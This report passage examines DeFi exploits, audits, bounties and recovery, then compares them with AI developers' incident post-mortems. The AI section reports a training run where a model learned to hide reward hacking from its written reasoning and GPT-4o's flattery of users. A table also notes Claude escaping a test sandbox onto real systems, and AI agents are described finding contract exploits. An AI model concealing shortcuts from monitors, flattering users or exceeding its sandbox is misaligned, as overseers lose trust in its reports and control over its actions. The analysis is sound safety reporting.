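The percentages imply a total of about 742,000 rsETH, with about 153,000 of it on other chains. Holders on those chains would therefore lose a much larger share of their value if they alone bore the shortage than if all holders shared it. Aave had a $54 million reserve that could have absorbed part of its loss if all holders shared the shortage. If only holders on other chains bore it, Aave's loss would have been nearly twice as large, and its rules would not have triggered the reserve. The founders of the imaginary lender faced a similar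 choice about who bears the loss when backing falls below 100%. Two days after the theft, Kelp had not announced its choice, and Aave had to plan for both.

The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* (2026) reports that a recovery effort called DeFi United had raised more than $300 million by 9 May. LayerZero contributed 10,000 ether, half as a donation and half as a loan to Aave. The bridge itself could not make up the loss, so users' chances of getting their money back depended on other companies' willingness to help.

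### Kelp and LayerZero on who was responsible

LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), published the day after the theft, blamed Kelp's use of a single verifier. LayerZero wrote that it had recommended several, that Kelp had used one anyway, and that the protocol had "functioned exactly as intended". Kelp replied a day later that the theft was an attack on LayerZero's infrastructure. Kelp said that a single verifier was the default in LayerZero's documentation and that this default had been "affirmatively confirmed as appropriate" when the subject came up.

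In a longer memo published on 5 May, Kelp said that LayerZero staff had reviewed its settings over two and a half years, including in eight discussions, without warning that relying on one verifier was dangerous. CoinDesk notes that LayerZero's quickstart guide and an official example both listed LayerZero's verifier as the only required one. The memo also included a screenshot in which a LayerZero employee appears to write "No problem on using defaults either", though CoinDesk couldn't authenticate it.

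Kelp was not unusual in requiring only one verifier. *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack* cites data showing that about 47% of 2,665 active application contracts on LayerZero required one verifier, 45% required two, and about 5% required three or more.

LayerZero disputed the claim about defaults. A spokesperson told CoinDesk that nearly all the protocol's defaults used several verifiers, and that where a template listed only one, it was a dummy that rejected every message until the developer chose a real one. The spokesperson also said Kelp had started with several verifiers and "manually downgraded" to one. LayerZero's full report says Kelp had reduced the number of required verifiers from two to one. OpenZeppelin, which had no part in the dispute, agreed with Kelp about the default but noted that LayerZero's documentation recommended at least two verifiers.

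The two companies seem to mean different things by "default". Kelp's documentary evidence mostly concerns the value in an example that developers copy, while LayerZero's answer mostly concerns the value its contracts apply when an application chooses nothing. The settings can also differ for each pair of blockchains, so the screenshot, even if genuine, doesn't show how many verifiers "defaults" meant on the route in question. LayerZero's claim that Kelp went from two verifiers to one is easier to test, because changes to these settings are recorded on the blockchain. If the claim is right, Kelp weakened its own bridge, and the wording of a quickstart guide is a poor excuse for that.

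But LayerZero could also see that its verifier was acting alone, and it kept signing. On 8 May LayerZero (2026) apologized for how it had communicated since the attack and said it had made "a mistake" by letting its verifier act alone for high-value transactions. "We didn't police what our DVN [verifier] was securing", the company wrote. Ten days later its full report listed failures by both companies. Hypernative, a security vendor, had reached a similar conclusion two days after the theft.

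The most convincing account is that both companies share responsibility. A second, independent verifier would have rejected the false message, and sound data would have kept the first verifier from confirming it. The theft required both failures, so neither company's failure excuses the other's.

LayerZero's claim of "zero contagion" is weaker. The company said the attack affected only 0.14% of its applications, but that figure covers only the victims, not the 47% of contracts exposed to the same kind of failure. CoinDesk puts the market value associated with those contracts at more than $4.5 billion. The damage also spread to Aave, through the stolen tokens rather than LayerZero's messages.

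### Drift, Resolv and Bybit

Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, lost $285 million in the same month as the Kelp exploit. The failure was in the people and procedures that controlled the exchange. A contract can check that the right keys signed an instruction, but it can't check whether their owners understood it or had good reason to approve it. The safeguards for that are mostly procedural, such as confirming an unusual request through a second channel or delaying a major change long enough for someone else to object. An auditor who reads only the code can confirm how many signatures the exchange requires, but not that each signer decided independently.

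At Resolv, in March 2026, the weakness was further from the contracts, in the path from a code-hosting account to the authority to create tokens. The contracts accepted that authority, as intended. A company may treat its code-hosting account as an office tool and guard it less strictly than a key that can issue money. But if someone can reach the key through the account, the currency is only as secure as the account. To find such a path, a reviewer has to start with the power to create tokens and trace back through every machine and account that can reach it.

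A contract can limit the damage from a stolen key. Suppose a stablecoin has 100 million tokens in circulation, and its contract blocks the creation of more than 1 million a day without a second approval. A thief with a stolen key could then add at most 1% to the supply before the next day. Because this limit is part of the contract's code, auditors could ask for it in an ordinary audit even if they never look at the company's servers.

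The exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion from a Safe multisig wallet in February 2025. Safe's website showed Bybit's authorized signers a routine transfer, but the transaction they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet. LayerZero's report attributes the theft to the same North Korean group as the attack on Kelp. It was the largest crypto theft on record until October 2026, when Binance lost about $6.3 billion, according to *Binance Hit by Record-Breaking $6.3bn Hack in Largest Crypto Heist* (Poireault, 2026). Two days later, Binance had still not established how that theft happened, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Probes Wider Breach After Estimated $6.3 Billion Theft* (2026).

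Safe's contract worked correctly at Bybit, since it received enough valid signatures from the right owners. Proofs about that contract, such as Certora's, can't guarantee that a web page displays a transaction correctly. Several signers who rely on the same page provide only one check, because a false display misleads them all.

LayerZero's verifier had a similar weakness. It required a minimum number of signatures from a group of servers, but LayerZero held all the keys, and the servers relied on the same corrupted data.

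Signers need a way to check a transaction without relying on the website that proposes it. LayerZero describes one in OneSig, a multisig it built for its own use. Each signer's computer downloads the transactions and independently calculates the hash that the signer will approve, so the central server can't substitute another transaction unnoticed. Each signer also runs a private program that looks for anything unusual, and keeps its criteria secret from colleagues and the company. Outsiders can't easily assess these criteria, but an attacker would have to get past several different checks.

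### Whether the audits failed

Auditors can fairly reply that none of this was in scope. OpenZeppelin separates code risk from operational risk and treats Kelp as a textbook case of operational risk. Most of the losses that Gattermayer and colleagues recorded at audited projects also came from outside the audited parts. Nobody can expect auditors who received source files to have inspected a supplier's servers or a signer's screen.

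ChainSecurity's *KernelDAO Kernel Audit* shows how narrow an audit's scope can be. It covers the source files in one private repository at a stated commit. The auditors found one high-severity fault and four low-severity ones, and the developers corrected all five. Kelp belongs to KernelDAO, but the audit covers a different product, so it gives no assurance about Kelp's bridge. Someone who sees only the similar names and the word "audited" could easily miss this.

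Critics reply that projects advertise the word "audited" because users take it to cover the whole service. Token prices rise after a project publishes an audit, and buyers are probably not paying more just because the listed files are correct. Under the FTC's reasoning about Nomad's slogan, "audited" with no stated scope is a claim about the product that customers use. Auditors also benefit when clients display their names, so they bear some responsibility for how clients display them.

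The audit reports did not fail if they described the code correctly and stated their limits, but projects misled users when they let "audited" seem to cover the whole system. Auditors could reduce this misunderstanding without inspecting any servers. A report on a bridge like Kelp's could include this sentence: "This contract releases tokens whenever the configured verifiers approve a message, and we did not check how many the project requires." Few of the reports that Qasse and colleagues examined described the threats the auditors had assumed, so such sentences appear to be uncommon.

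Bug bounties can leave the same gap. Sujith Somraaj, a security researcher who had previously audited LayerZero, said after the theft that he had reported this pattern of attack through the company's bounty, and that LayerZero had rejected the report because an attacker would need to defeat every required verifier. Kelp had only one required verifier. LayerZero confirmed that its bounty excludes applications' own settings, because otherwise anyone could create an application, appoint themselves its only verifier, forge a message and claim the reward. That is a good reason not to pay for such reports, but LayerZero could still have acted on the warning, especially when nearly half of the active contracts had the same setting.

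### What a reviewer should ask

A reviewer can begin by checking who can change each setting. According to LayerZero's report, an ordinary account with a single key controlled Kelp's verifier settings. There is no sign that anyone stole the key, but whoever held it could have reduced five required verifiers to one. Requiring several verifiers therefore offers little assurance if one person can change the number. LayerZero now recommends a multisig for this role. The reviewer then has to check who could get hold of each key, which was the weak point at Resolv.

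Counting how many parties must agree is useful only if they are independent. Suppose each of two verifiers has a 1% chance of being deceived in a given year. If they are independent, the chance that both are deceived is 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. If half of each verifier's risk comes from a data provider they share, the chance that both are deceived is at least 0.5%, which is fifty times as high.

Some features that verifiers share matter more than others. Kelp alleges in a memo that 15 addresses had administrator rights over both LayerZero's verifier and one run by another company, Nethermind. CoinDesk had not verified this. According to LayerZero's report, administrators of its standard verifier contract can delay messages and withdraw fees, but they can't forge a confirmation. If both accounts are correct, the shared administrators could delay messages through both verifiers at once, but they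 couldn't approve a false transfer.

Whoever sets the defaults has power over the applications that use them. In its May apology, LayerZero wrote that an application using the defaults is "fully reliant" on LayerZero's own multisig, and that the company intended the defaults only for testing. At the time, the multisig required three of five signers, and LayerZero planned to raise this to seven of ten. The company also disclosed that one signer had used its signing device for a personal trade years earlier.

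LayerZero advises applications to fix every setting explicitly, even if the value they want matches the default, so that nobody else can change it later. But a fixed setting also misses improvements to the default, so it needs a date for review. LayerZero has been raising its defaults to five verifiers where possible and at least three everywhere, and a project that long ago fixed its setting at one will not benefit.

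For each outside service, the reviewer should ask what it does when its own sources fail. LayerZero's verifier kept working when it lost an outside data source. That is useful in an ordinary outage, but in this case it left the verifier with only the corrupted servers. The verifier now requires several independent sources to agree. If they can't, it should stop signing, and users' transfers will have to wait. A project that sells fast transfers may not like that choice, so the reviewer should ask whether the project made it deliberately and told its users. Kelp has since moved rsETH to Chainlink, a competing service, and a reviewer would need to ask the same questions about Chainlink.

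Someone has to check the combination of settings, keys and services. In the Kelp case, LayerZero treated the choice of verifiers as the application's responsibility, while Kelp said it had relied on LayerZero's documentation and staff. LayerZero has now built part of the check into its verifier, which reads an application's settings before signing and does not sign if it is the only verifier required. An application can still appoint another company as its sole verifier, and LayerZero's contracts will accept messages verified by that company alone.

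## What caught failures after launch

Once a protocol is live, its team has to find any remaining faults before a thief does, or notice an attack early enough to limit the damage. Outside researchers have prevented some very large losses by reporting faults privately. Monitoring, pauses and withdrawal limits can reduce losses once an attack has begun. In August 2026 the operators of one blockchain went further and erased nearly two hours of the chain's history.

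### Bug bounties

Optimism is a blockchain that handles transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and relies on it for security. On 2 February 2022, Jay Freeman, a software developer, reported that anyone could create unlimited ether on Optimism. When a contract was deleted, Optimism paid out the contract's balance but also left it in place, so the total amount of ether rose.

No audit had covered this code. OpenZeppelin (2021) spent seven weeks on Optimism's contracts from March 2021, but excluded the software that runs the network and assumed it worked as documented. The developers introduced the fault that July. According to Optimism's *Self-Destruct Inflation Vulnerability Postmortem* (2022), colleagues reviewed the change carefully, but the line that needed correcting was in a file the change didn't touch. The change was part of an upgrade that added about 36,000 lines and removed 47,000.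 The team didn't have the upgrade audited, because it mostly deleted code and qualified auditors were hard to find.

In *Attacking an Ethereum L2 with Unbridled Optimism*, Freeman (2022) describes running basic tests on every new blockchain. On Optimism, the main account records always showed a balance of zero, because the developers kept the real balances in a separate token contract. This was not a vulnerability in itself, but it meant that every operation involving ether had to be redirected to that contract. Months later, Freeman found an operation that was not redirected. Freeman had gone back to "that thing I saw that felt off" both for the bounty, which had a maximum of $2,000,042, and to find a subject for a conference talk.

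Optimism had launched the bounty less than three weeks earlier, and its scope left out the faulty software, as the audit's had. So Freeman had to send an email instead, then message a developer to make sure the email hadn't gone to spam. The team had a fix running about three hours after the email. Every known operator, including two projects that had copied Optimism's code, had the fix within 32 hours. Optimism still paid the full amount and added the software to the bounty's scope.

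Polygon, another network linked to Ethereum, was slower to install its fix. One of its contracts held over 9.2 billion of the 10 billion MATIC, Polygon's token, and lacked a check on the sender's balance. Cyfrin, a security firm, notes that the contract had been live for nearly a year and a half before anyone reported this. Polygon's *All You Need to Know About the Recent Network Upgrade* (2021) gives the times:

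| Time in December 2021 (UTC) | Event | Hours since first report |
|---|---|---|
| 3rd, 10:11 | A researcher reports the fault | 0 |
| 3rd, 16:18 | Polygon confirms it | 6 |
| 4th, 04:26 | The test network has the fix | 18 |
| 4th, 13:46 | A thief begins taking MATIC | 28 |
| 4th, 18:53 | A second researcher reports the fault | 33 |
| 4th, 21:08 | Polygon tells validators, who approve new blocks, to upgrade | 35 |
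| 5th, 07:27 | Over 90% of validators have the fix | 45 |

The thief took 801,601 MATIC, worth about $2.1 million, and Polygon's foundation covered the loss. Polygon also paid the two researchers about $3.46 million. The Block's *'Critical' Polygon bug put $24 billion in tokens at risk* (2021) values the exposed tokens at over $24 billion, though nobody could have sold most of a token's supply near the market price. Polygon's timeline doesn't explain how the thief learned of the fault. The thief may have found it independently or heard about it through a leak from the repair.

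Both teams hid their fixes at first because of that second risk. Optimism placed its fix among unrelated changes. Polygon upgraded its network and didn't explain why until several weeks later, so in the meantime users could not know why the network's rules had changed. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polygon loses $2 million to a vulnerability* reports that the unannounced upgrade "raised some eyebrows". When many projects share a fault, a maintainer can sometimes protect them before disclosing it. OpenZeppelin's *UUPSUpgradeable Vulnerability Post-mortem* reports that in 2021 the firm completed the setup of more than 150 of other people's vulnerable contracts before it published the details.

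Bounties cost little relative to the money they protect. In February 2022 the bridge Wormhole fixed a fault on the day it was reported and later paid $10 million for the report. An earlier repair had undone the contract's initialization, leaving the contract without an owner, much like Parity's library in 2017. PortSwigger's *Critical security flaw patched on the same day it was submitted* puts the assets in the contract at $736 million, so the reward was about 1.4% of the money at risk. But Wormhole had started its bounty only after losing $323 million that February, according to The Block's *Wormhole announces $10 million bug bounty payout* (2022). Its maximum has since fallen to $1 million, according to Immunefi's *Wormhole* (2022), a listing last updated in November 2026. By contrast, the exchange Uniswap offered up to $15.5 million in 2024, McGrath (2024) reports in *Uniswap offers biggest-ever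 ‘bug bounty,’ promises up to $15.5 million*.

A large bounty doesn't ensure that anyone looks in the right place. Balancer's bounty drew a report of one rounding fault in 2023, but no report of the related fault exploited in the 2025 attack. The security researcher samczsun argues that higher bounties won't stop hacks because bounties are passive, while "security is an active process". Freeman objects that some projects use bounties to pass the cost of basic design work on to outsiders instead of hiring enough experts.

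### Volunteers

Some researchers review projects without being asked. In August 2021, samczsun, then at the investment firm Paradigm, was browsing casually and found a fault in a fundraising platform run by the exchange SushiSwap. It put about $350 million of ether at risk. In *Two Rights Might Make A Wrong*, samczsun attributes the fault to two components that were each safe alone but unsafe together. With help from colleagues, the team fixed it in under five hours and lost nothing, according to CoinDesk's *White Hats Just Defused a Potential $350M Heist on SushiSwap* (2021).

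A volunteer can follow a problem beyond any audit's scope and costs the project nothing. However, the project has no control over whether one turns up, and the volunteer can't make the team act. For instance, a GitHub user recommended a step that would have kept Parity's wallets from being frozen, but Parity put it off.

### Monitoring and pauses

Monitoring software can raise an alarm only about events it has been set up to detect. Freeman found that someone who worked for the block explorer Etherscan had accidentally triggered Optimism's fault on Christmas Eve 2021. Nobody raised an alarm in the 40 days before Freeman's report, and Optimism admitted that its systems would not have detected a deliberate attack either. A program that regularly compared the amount of ether on Optimism with the amount locked for it on Ethereum could have detected the difference.

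Stellar, a payments blockchain, had a longer failure in 2025. Stellar Development Foundation's *State archival issue post-mortem* describes a bug in a new storage feature that began corrupting records on 4 September. The foundation discovered the bug 35 days later, after it had corrupted 478 records. It contained the problem within a day but took another two weeks to resolve it. No attacker was involved, so software that monitored only for suspicious withdrawals would have missed the bug.

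Monitoring works best when it can trigger a pause. At Balancer, an automatic pause protected the newest pools in 2025, but attackers drained older ones whose pause powers had expired. A pause also stops honest users from withdrawing, and anyone who steals the pause key can lock them out. It may also alert attackers that there is a vulnerability to find.

After its near miss, Optimism wrote rules for when to stop its system. The team will stop it if an attack is under way or if they suspect that knowledge of a vulnerability has spread. Otherwise, they will keep it running while they prepare a fix. Polygon kept its network running throughout the theft in 2021. Under Optimism's rules, Polygon would have stopped the network as soon as anyone noticed the first stolen tokens.

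### Withdrawal limits

A withdrawal limit caps how much can leave a system in a given time, whoever makes the withdrawal. It works without detecting an attack, so it can slow down one that nobody foresaw. Suppose a bridge lets at most $1 million leave in any 60 minutes. A thief who exploits a fault unnoticed for two hours can take about $2 million, even if the bridge holds $500 million. The drawback is that ordinary users have to wait whenever they collectively want to move more than the limit.

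The limit also has to measure value correctly. Wormhole's limiter is called the Governor. Trail of Bits' *Wormhole Governors and Watchers* (2023) lists 17 findings, none rated above low, and one is that the Governor relies on a single outside source for token prices. If that source reported a $2,000 token at $1, an error similar to the one in Moonwell's oracle, a thief could remove 2,000 times as much before reaching the limit. A thief could also stay below the limit by withdrawing slowly. Freeman points out that someone who had secretly created ether on Optimism could have done this, and each withdrawal would have looked legitimate.

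### The Cronos rollback

On 30 August 2026, an attacker drove up the price of TONIC, a rarely traded token, about a hundredfold and borrowed $120.4 million against it from Tectonic, the largest lender on the Cronos blockchain. The Block's *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback* (2026) summarizes the post-mortem that Cronos published a week later. The team noticed the attack after about 36 minutes. The validators then stopped the whole blockchain and restored it to the last block before the attack, which erased 1 hour and 54 minutes of history. This reversed about $111.2 million of the loans. The other $9.19 million had already moved to other blockchains, where Cronos's validators couldn't reverse transactions.

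More than an hour passed between the discovery and the halt, so a faster response might have kept more of the money on Cronos. A limit of $1 million an hour on transfers to other chains would have reduced the amount that left from $9.19 million to about $2 million.

White, in *Crypto.com-affiliated Cronos blockchain halted after Tectonic theft*, reports that Cronos was down for almost 24 hours, but according to the post-mortem, blocks resumed about 11 hours after the attack began. The Cronos Network (2026) announcement gives a restart time of 23:49 UTC on the same day, which supports the shorter figure. Some services took longer to return. Tatum, which supplies blockchain data to developers, had to reprocess more than 10,000 blocks because its records no longer matched the chain.

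The rollback also reversed every unrelated transaction in that period. A customer who paid a shop $1,000 on Cronos during those two hours and left with the goods would have gotten the $1,000 back. The shop would have been relying on finality, the guarantee that a confirmed payment stays confirmed. The validators broke that guarantee to restore money to Tectonic's lenders.

Daodu (2026), in *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit*, asks what stops validators who can erase a theft from erasing other transactions. On Cronos, the main safeguard is the validators' own restraint. White notes that the chain has relatively few validators and that Crypto.com, the exchange that launched it, controls many of them. Daodu argues that Bitcoin and Ethereum are protected by the difficulty of coordinating thousands of independent operators, not by any mathematical barrier.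 Ethereum's operators did coordinate after The DAO's loss in 2016, but they used a special rule to move the stolen money and left other people's transactions in place.

Cronos called the rollback "a hard decision" but defended it because restarting without it would have left the attacker in control of the borrowed money. That argument is strong when $111 million is at stake and the lost history is short, but much weaker for small thefts. Flow, another blockchain, proposed a rollback in December 2025 after a $3.9 million exploit. It dropped the plan when partners objected that rewriting history would undermine decentralization and create operational risks, according to *Flow scraps blockchain 'rollback' plan after community backlash over decentralization* (2025). Its replacement plan kept the history, restricted accounts, and destroyed fraudulent tokens.

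Halting a chain without rewinding it is less disruptive and can still prevent large losses. BNB Smart Chain halted in October 2022 after an attack. *'The issue is contained now'* (Locke, 2022) values the attack at $100 million, while Beyer's list of incidents gives $586 million. The larger figure probably includes tokens that the attacker created but couldn't move off the chain before it stopped.

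Validators who are willing to halt or rewind their chain should tell users in advance under what conditions they would do so and how far back they would go. A shop could then wait that long after a payment before handing over anything expensive.

### Why an audit loses value when the code stays the same

An audit report records what its reviewers found with the knowledge and tools of the time, and attackers keep learning after its date. The SushiSwap fault resembled one that an attacker had used against another project, Opyn, a year earlier. After the SushiSwap report, Trail of Bits' *Detecting MISO and Opyn’s msg.value reuse vulnerability with Slither* (2021) announced free tools that detect both. A contract audited in early 2020 could therefore have contained a fault that few reviewers knew to look for but anyone could scan for by the end of 2021. In May 2026 the trading network THORChain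 lost $10.8 million through an already known weakness in the signature scheme protecting its vaults.

The cost of searching also matters. If a contract holds $10,000 and a specialist's time to study it costs $5,000, an attacker needs better than even odds of success to profit on average. If a search costs $1.22, odds of one in 5,000 are enough.

The $1.22 comes from a project in which researchers at Anthropic and the training program MATS tested AI agents in simulation, as quoted in *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts* (Schneier, 2025). On contracts that had been hacked after the models' training data ended, three models produced attacks worth $4.6 million in total. The researchers then gave two of the models 2,849 recent contracts with no known faults. Each found two new faults, worth $3,694 together. Running one of the models, GPT-5, on all of the contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract,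 which leaves a trivial profit of $218, but the models are now a year old.

zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* concludes that a three-year-old audit is "almost worthless" in most cases, even if the code hasn't changed. The firm sells audits and an AI auditing tool, so it benefits if projects agree. It overstates the point, since an old audit still led developers to fix the faults it found. But the absence of further findings in an old report is now weak evidence that there is nothing left to find.

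### How much of the increase is due to AI

zkSecurity cites counts by the security firm PeckShield, which recorded 16 hacks in January 2026, 15 in February and 20 in March, then around 40 a month from April to June and 50 in August. Losses in August were $136 million, about half of July's, or roughly $2.7 million per hack. Frequent, smaller thefts are what one would expect if searching had become cheaper. zkSecurity describes the growth in attacks on small projects as exponential, but the total doubled in April and then stayed level for three months.

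These counts can't show that AI caused the increase. A blockchain records an attacker's transactions, but not how the attacker found the fault. More projects, more abandoned contracts or more thorough counting could also have raised the total. Defenders use AI too, so the number of hacks depends on both sides' progress. OtterSec founder Robert Chen also notes in Sui's *AI Is Reshaping the Smart Contract Security Arms Race*, a summary of a panel of security experts, that some of the biggest recent exploits didn't involve contract faults. A better test would compare hack rates before and after late 2025 among unchanged contracts of similar age. If AI caused the increase by making it cheaper to search for faults, the rate should have risen most for contracts that hold little money.

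The case for repeated review doesn't depend on the answer, because different reviewers find different faults. On the same panel, Certora chief executive Seth Hallem described a project in which a researcher and an AI model each found seven critical bugs, but only three were the same, making 11 in total. The model therefore found three of the researcher's seven bugs, or about 43%. If it was equally likely to find bugs the researcher missed, its own seven would be about 43% of all the bugs, which suggests that there were about 16 and that roughly five were still undiscovered. The true number could easily be higher, because some bugs are easy for everyone to find and others are hard for everyone.

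zkSecurity recommends a new review every few months for live protocols, as well as after important changes to the code or new discoveries in the field. Someone then has to check the results. The client in Hallem's example had dismissed most of a long list of AI-generated reports as noise, and the serious bugs were found only when the researcher had the model rank what remained. Bounty programs face the same problem on a larger scale, and zkSecurity says that closing them because of worthless AI reports is becoming normal. That also shuts out people like Freeman.

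Easier searching for flaws may also make guarantees harder for users to check, because firms may withhold the specifications that show what "verified" means. Cosmin Radoi, chief executive of the verification firm Asymptotic, told the panel that the firm had planned to publish its specifications but decided against it because AI agents could use them to find poorly verified parts of a system.

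## AI incident reports that show the same kinds of gap

Companies that develop AI models also publish post-mortems, and some describe the same kinds of gap as DeFi post-mortems. In five cases from 2025 and 2026, the developer ran something different from what it had described, tested or intended.

| What failed | Case | Description or intention | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Meta's Llama 4 | A public ranking showed how good the new model was | The ranked version was not the released one |
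| Build | Anthropic's Claude, 2025 | Equally good answers on every type of chip | A compiler fault sometimes discarded the likeliest next word |
| Settings | Claude, same period | The same | Some requests went to the wrong servers, and some answers contained stray characters |
| Settings | A Google training run | No penalties for what a model writes in its reasoning | A penalty reached the reasoning by accident |
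| Discounted warning | OpenAI's GPT-4o | ChatGPT should not flatter its users | An update made it flatter them more |
| Settings, then discounted evidence | Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | A simulation with no internet access | Claude reached the internet and broke into real systems |

Outsiders can check much less about AI incidents than about DeFi exploits, because the servers and logs behind most AI products are private. Readers mostly have to rely on the developer's account of what happened. Llama 4 is the exception, because anyone could download the model and compare it with the ranked version.

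### Version: Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. The announcement cited a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. The score ranked second, but testers noticed within days that it came from a different version of Maverick than the one Meta had released.

LMArena responded that "Meta should have made it clearer" that the ranked model was customized to appeal to human voters, in a statement reproduced by the programmer Willison (2025). The site published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the released version to the ranking and changed its rules. The released version did much worse, ranking below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports these results and quotes a post that puts it in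 32nd place.

The headline of heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* is harsher than the facts in the article warrant. The article acknowledges that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customized models. Meta's announcement, which Willison also quotes, attributed the score to "an experimental chat version". That was accurate, but it appeared in a description of Maverick, so a developer choosing a model to download could easily have assumed that the score applied to the download. The audit of KernelDAO's other product could mislead a user of Kelp's bridge in the same way.

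Part of the high score came from the length and formatting of the answers. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* notes that the experimental version fell from second to fifth place when LMArena adjusted for both. That drop is much smaller than the one to 32nd, so the two versions probably differed in more than length and formatting.

A reader could have caught the mismatch by comparing model names. LMArena listed the ranked model as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" and later listed the released one as "Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct". Like the commit hash in an audit report, the ranked model's name identifies the version that was evaluated, but this is only useful if someone compares it with the version that was released.

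### Build: a compiler fault in Claude

Anthropic runs its Claude models on three types of chip and aims for equally good answers on all of them. In August and early September 2025, three faults made some answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces one fault to XLA, a compiler that prepares programs for Google's chips.

To write text, a language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and software then picks one of the most likely. Suppose that after "The sky is" the model gives "blue" 90%, "clear" 6% and "gray" 4%. If the software mistakenly drops "blue", it will choose "clear" 60% of the time and "gray" 40%. The user then gets a worse answer even though the model's probabilities were correct.

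At Anthropic, as at Euler and GMX, a repair led to a worse problem. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software occasionally dropped the most probable token, and added a workaround. In late August 2025, it deployed new code that it believed fixed the cause, and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens. This method sometimes returned completely wrong results.

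As with the Vyper compiler, reading the source code would not have revealed the fault. The Vyper fault behaved the same way every time, so a single test could expose it, but this one depended on how many requests the chips were processing together, which operations ran before and after, and whether debugging tools were on. The same question could get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. Anthropic confirmed the fault in the Haiku 3.5 model. It also reversed the change for Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, although it never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4. It then switched to an exact method, which is slightly less efficient.

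### Settings: misrouted requests and a misplaced penalty

Anthropic's other two faults were in its server configuration. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made this far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests were misrouted. The second fault, a misconfiguration on 25 August, occasionally assigned high probability to very unlikely tokens, so a few people who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai characters.

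About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. A low error rate can affect many people if they send enough messages. Someone who sends 50, each with an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, has about a one in three chance of being affected. In practice, the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server as the first, so some people got many bad answers and others got none.

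The same rate is very hard to see in a test score. If a model normally gets 80% of 1,000 test questions right and eight questions go to the wrong server, its score falls by at most 0.8 percentage points, less than the usual random variation of about 1.3 points. Anthropic adds that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which hid the problem further. A test that doesn't go through the live routing system can't detect a routing error.

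Users had been complaining since early August. Anthropic had trouble telling these complaints apart from ordinary dissatisfaction, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. It began investigating in late August and had fixes for all three faults by 12 September. It then developed more sensitive tests and planned to run them continuously on the live system.

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, lists it as resolved on 17 September. According to the linked post-mortem, the routing fix was still rolling out to Amazon's cloud service. At most 0.18% of requests there had been misrouted, but a customer of that service who read only the log would have thought the fix was complete.

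Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Google avoids penalizing this reasoning because a model might learn to keep taking shortcuts without mentioning them. But *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalized the reasoning.

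*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run without the penalty, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

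A monitor that counted only the hacks the model mentioned could see a decline even as hacking increased. If the model hacked 1,000 tasks at the start and 26% more, or 1,260, at the end, then by Google's percentages it would mention about 888 hacks at the start and 801 at the end, a fall of 10%. This calculation is rough because the 26% describes features of the solutions and isn't a direct count of hacks.

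The run was small and not part of any production model, so the failure was in training practice, not in a deployed system. Anthropic has made the same mistake as Google. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discloses that several misconfigurations caused some of its training runs to use the written reasoning by accident. In April 2026 the company stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month, rebuilt the system, and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for various problems. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that such accidents can make a model look better behaved than it is.

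Training can change a model's behavior and also make the written record of that behavior less reliable. DeFi has no close equivalent, because the blockchain still records every transaction even when a faulty contract loses everyone's money.

### A discounted warning: GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages this. OpenAI had tested the same version it deployed, so comparing the two would not have revealed the problem.

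OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model did well on fixed sets of questions and that the small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

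The user trial was a weaker check than it seemed. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated answers more likely. This update added a rating based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which the trial also counted. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, the training would push the model toward agreement, and that would count as an improvement in the trial.

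OpenAI had also tested the update's components separately, and each had looked beneficial. It initially assessed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

When a few testers had a vague feeling about the release, OpenAI could have asked them for examples and compared the old and new models on those. A company can't cancel every release over such feelings, and some of these testers were more concerned about tone and style. Trail of Bits' finding of "undetermined severity" at Balancer needed the same kind of follow-up as the testers' concerns. In both cases, experienced people gave a warning but couldn't yet show that the problem mattered.

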